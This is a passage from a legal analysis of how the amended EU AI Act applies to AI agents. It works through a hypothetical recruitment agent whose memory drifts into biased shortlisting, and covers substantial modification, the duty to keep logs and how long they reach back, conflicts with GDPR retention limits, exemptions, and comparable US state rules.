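The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to help such a company by supplying sufficient technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of sale could therefore leave the company with all the duties but without the documentation. The exception is fair to a provider that never intended its product for recruitment, but a deployer needs to check the terms for such a sentence before putting the agent to a new use.

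A provider that builds its agent on someone else's model must agree in writing with the supplier on what information, access and help the supplier will give. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces a passage that lets the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI oversight, offer free template terms for these agreements. Since the 2026 amendment, failing to cooperate or to make the agreement can lead to a fine.

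The amendment also changed who supervises whom. If one company develops both the model and the agent, the AI Office generally supervises that company and receives its incident reports, and can order it to retain data and documents. A separate employer that uses the agent remains under a national authority. One incident may therefore involve two regulators, each with only part of the records unless they share them.

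### A recruitment agent whose memory changes

Suppose a software company sells a recruitment agent to a chain of shops. The agent reads applications, ranks the applicants and records which ones the recruiters choose. At launch, it shortlists 40% of qualified applicants, whether or not they have taken a career break. The recruiters slightly favour people without a break, and the agent's memory accumulates notes about this preference. Over the next sixteen months, the shortlist rate for applicants with a break falls by one percentage point a month, to 24%. The model's weights, the harness and the instructions do not change during this time.

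Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The agent still ranks applicants, so its purpose is the same. Compliance is probably affected, because many people take career breaks to look after children or recover from an illness, and the new rankings may discriminate against them. So the case depends on whether a fuller memory counts as a "change to an AI system" and on what the provider foresaw.

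Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour. If an agent adapts within a session in ways its provider foresaw, tested and documented, there is no substantial modification. If it updates its weights from data gathered in use, that may be a substantial modification. They regard emergent drift as the hardest case, for example when memory that persists across sessions gradually shifts what the agent does. In their view, the provider must record versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules, because otherwise it can't tell a real change from ordinary variation. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't meet the Act's requirements.

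That conclusion seems right for an agent whose provider has no way to notice drift, but their argument has two weak points. They present the conclusion as the current legal position, although the high-risk requirements didn't yet apply in April 2026 and the EU then postponed them. They also cite Rath's work on the Agent Stability Index as an empirical study showing that degradation is measurable, but the agents in that study were simulated.

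The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding guide to EU product law, can support a narrower reading. As Nannini and colleagues explain, it treats a software change as substantial if the change alters the product's functions or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. The shops' agent arguably doesn't meet the last condition, because nobody has supplied it again. There was also no update, and no day on which anyone modified the agent. On this reading, the new rankings aren't a modification, though they may be a defect.

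The Act's text suggests that learning in use can count as a modification. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer continues to use the system. It exempts changes to a learning system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented, much like the FDA's change plans for medical devices. This exemption would have little point if such learning never counted as a modification.

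If a forecast as general as "the agent will adapt to recruiters' preferences" were enough, the exemption would cover almost any drift and leave the rule with little effect. Since the exemption covers performance as well as the change itself, the provider would be safer setting limits, such as a maximum gap between shortlist rates for equally qualified groups. The shops' agent would then exceed those limits on an identifiable date.

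The shops' agent has probably undergone a substantial modification, unless the provider documented a range that includes a 16-point gap. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance on agents that change while in use, so a provider can't rely on either reading yet.

### Who made the change, and who must notice

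Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a deployer that *makes* a substantial modification. The software company designed the memory, and the recruiters filled it by choosing applicants, following the instructions. It would be strange if that alone made their employer the provider. The more sensible view is that the software company remains the provider and has to deal with the modification. The answer would change if the shops had used a note in the memory to tell the agent to avoid people with career breaks.

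The dispute over modification is also less important for two reasons. The provider of a recruitment system normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so even a substantial modification wouldn't require an outside auditor. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This is close to what happened here, since recruiters mostly choose from the shortlist the agent gave them. The provider had to guard against this feedback whether or not the result counts as a modification.

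Both companies have a duty to notice drift, but each has limited information. The deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the instructions don't mention shortlist rates, it may never calculate them. It may also have too few applicants to detect a change. With 50 qualified applicants who have had a career break, the shops would expect to shortlist 20 at the original rate. They would shortlist 12 or fewer by chance only about 1% of the time, so that result should prompt an investigation. A small firm with ten such applicants would expect to shortlist four, and it would shortlist two or fewer about 17% of the time even without drift.

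The provider has more data if its customers share theirs, but each customer's agent has a different memory. If the agent becomes harsher towards career breaks at one firm and more lenient at another, the average across firms may not change. The provider should therefore look at each customer's data separately.

A fixed test avoids much of this difficulty. The provider can write pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one includes a career break, and run them regularly against a copy of each customer's memory. It could detect the drift long before a rejected applicant complained. The instructions should specify who runs the test, how often, and what result requires the deployer to stop using the agent.

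If the new rankings breach EU equality law, they may also count as a serious incident. The shops would then have to inform the software company immediately, and the software company would have to report within 15 days. Proving discrimination usually takes longer than that, so the company would have good reason to submit an incomplete first report, which the Act allows.

### How far back six months reaches

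The Act requires providers and deployers to keep their logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The table compares this minimum with some of the longer delays on record and with the 30-day default limit that OpenAI published in 2025 for storing API prompts and answers.

| Event | Delay | Would a 30-day log reach back to the start? | Would a six-month log? |
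|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tells customers about its routing fault | 35 days | No | Yes |
| OpenAI documents the Medicare access | 54 days | No | Yes |
| Services Australia finds OpenAI's email | 84 days | No | Yes |
| Facchini detects the change in GPT-4.1 | About a year | No | No |

A deployer that relied on the model supplier's copy would have lost the start of the record in all four cases. The Act may not fill this gap, because providers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, and the supplier of a general-purpose model isn't necessarily the provider of the high-risk system built on it. The company that builds the agent should therefore save its own copy of each prompt and answer, and its written agreement with the supplier should cover whatever only the supplier can record.

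Six months of logs is enough to investigate most sudden faults but not slow drift. When someone examines the shops' agent after sixteen months, the oldest log dates from month ten, when the shortlist rate had already fallen to 30%. The logs show the last 6 percentage points of the fall but not the first 10. If drift is steady for $T$ months and the company keeps logs for $R$ months, the logs cover only a fraction $R/T$ of it, here 6/16 or about 38%.

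Keeping either every log for years or a good baseline would solve this. The Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. If the provider includes in it the invented applications and the agent's original rankings of them, anyone can repeat the test later and measure the whole change. To explain why a particular person was rejected in month three, the company would still need the original log.

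According to IAPP, most medium-sized companies have a retention policy, but they often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Data protection and the duty to keep logs

Recruitment logs are full of personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long a company may keep such data. The AI Act doesn't override those limits. Under *Article 26*, the six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise.

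For the first six months, the conflict is usually manageable because the GDPR lets a company keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation, even if the person asks for erasure. After that, the company needs another reason, such as a possible legal claim. A chain of shops would struggle to justify keeping every application for five years in case its agent drifts. Deleting everything as soon as the law permits is also unwise if rejected applicants can still sue.

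The agent's memory is harder to classify, because Article 12 doesn't settle whether its contents belong in the log. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data-protection authority issued guidance on agents in February 2026. The authority wants companies to separate an agent's memory by user and by purpose, set strict retention periods and make it possible to erase a person's data. These measures also help to control drift, since old notes can't influence rankings for ever. But if the company erases a note, it may no longer be able to explain a ranking that depended on it. Because of the gap in Article 12, it is unclear whether the duty to keep logs would justify keeping a copy.

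One solution is to separate the agent's working memory from the copy kept as evidence. The company deletes the note from the working memory but keeps the earlier version for a fixed period, in storage that the agent can't reach and only a few named people can open. It can replace names with codes and keep the key elsewhere. The coded data are still personal data, so the company has to delete them when the period ends.

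Checking for bias creates a further conflict, because finding out whether an agent disadvantages disabled applicants requires knowing who is disabled, and the GDPR gives health data special protection. The amended Act allows providers and deployers to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't oblige deployers to do this check. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An outside investigator who arrives afterwards can't repeat the calculation, so the company should keep the totals and the method.

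### Systems without these duties

Most agents will not come under the Act's high-risk rules. Nannini and colleagues classify agents by use. They find that an agent that screens applicants is high-risk, while a technically identical one that summarises meetings is generally subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. Coding agents, customer-service agents and personal assistants also usually fall outside the high-risk rules. Their providers may have duties under other laws, including the GDPR.

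Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which would probably cover someone in Yue's position sorting private email. The Act also exempts open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write comparable safety requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

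A system used for an Annex III purpose can also be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document why the system qualifies. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a provider couldn't avoid the duties by describing the ranking of applicants as clerical work. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026.

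An agent's legal category doesn't always match the harm it can do. The purchasing agent can spend a company's money and delete its records without being classed as high-risk, while a recruitment tool that only suggests an order for reading applications may be subject to the full set of duties. This makes sense for a law concerned mainly with health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that wants logs and monitoring to protect itself from its own agents has to set them up on its own initiative.

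### Rules in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of these duties, and state and city rules vary in what they cover. Some are stricter than the EU's on recruitment. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months. In the shops' case, those records would cover all sixteen months. In New York City, an independent auditor carries out bias audits, whereas in the EU the provider of a recruitment agent can usually do its own assessment.

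California also requires large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law applies to few developers. Because it depends on the model rather than its use, it could cover an incident with a general-purpose agent that the EU wouldn't class as high-risk.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor has less reason than the company to overlook a change, but a system that starts to drift the day after an audit could do so for almost a year before the next one. Between audits, somebody inside the company still has to compare the system's current behaviour with its behaviour at the last audit.
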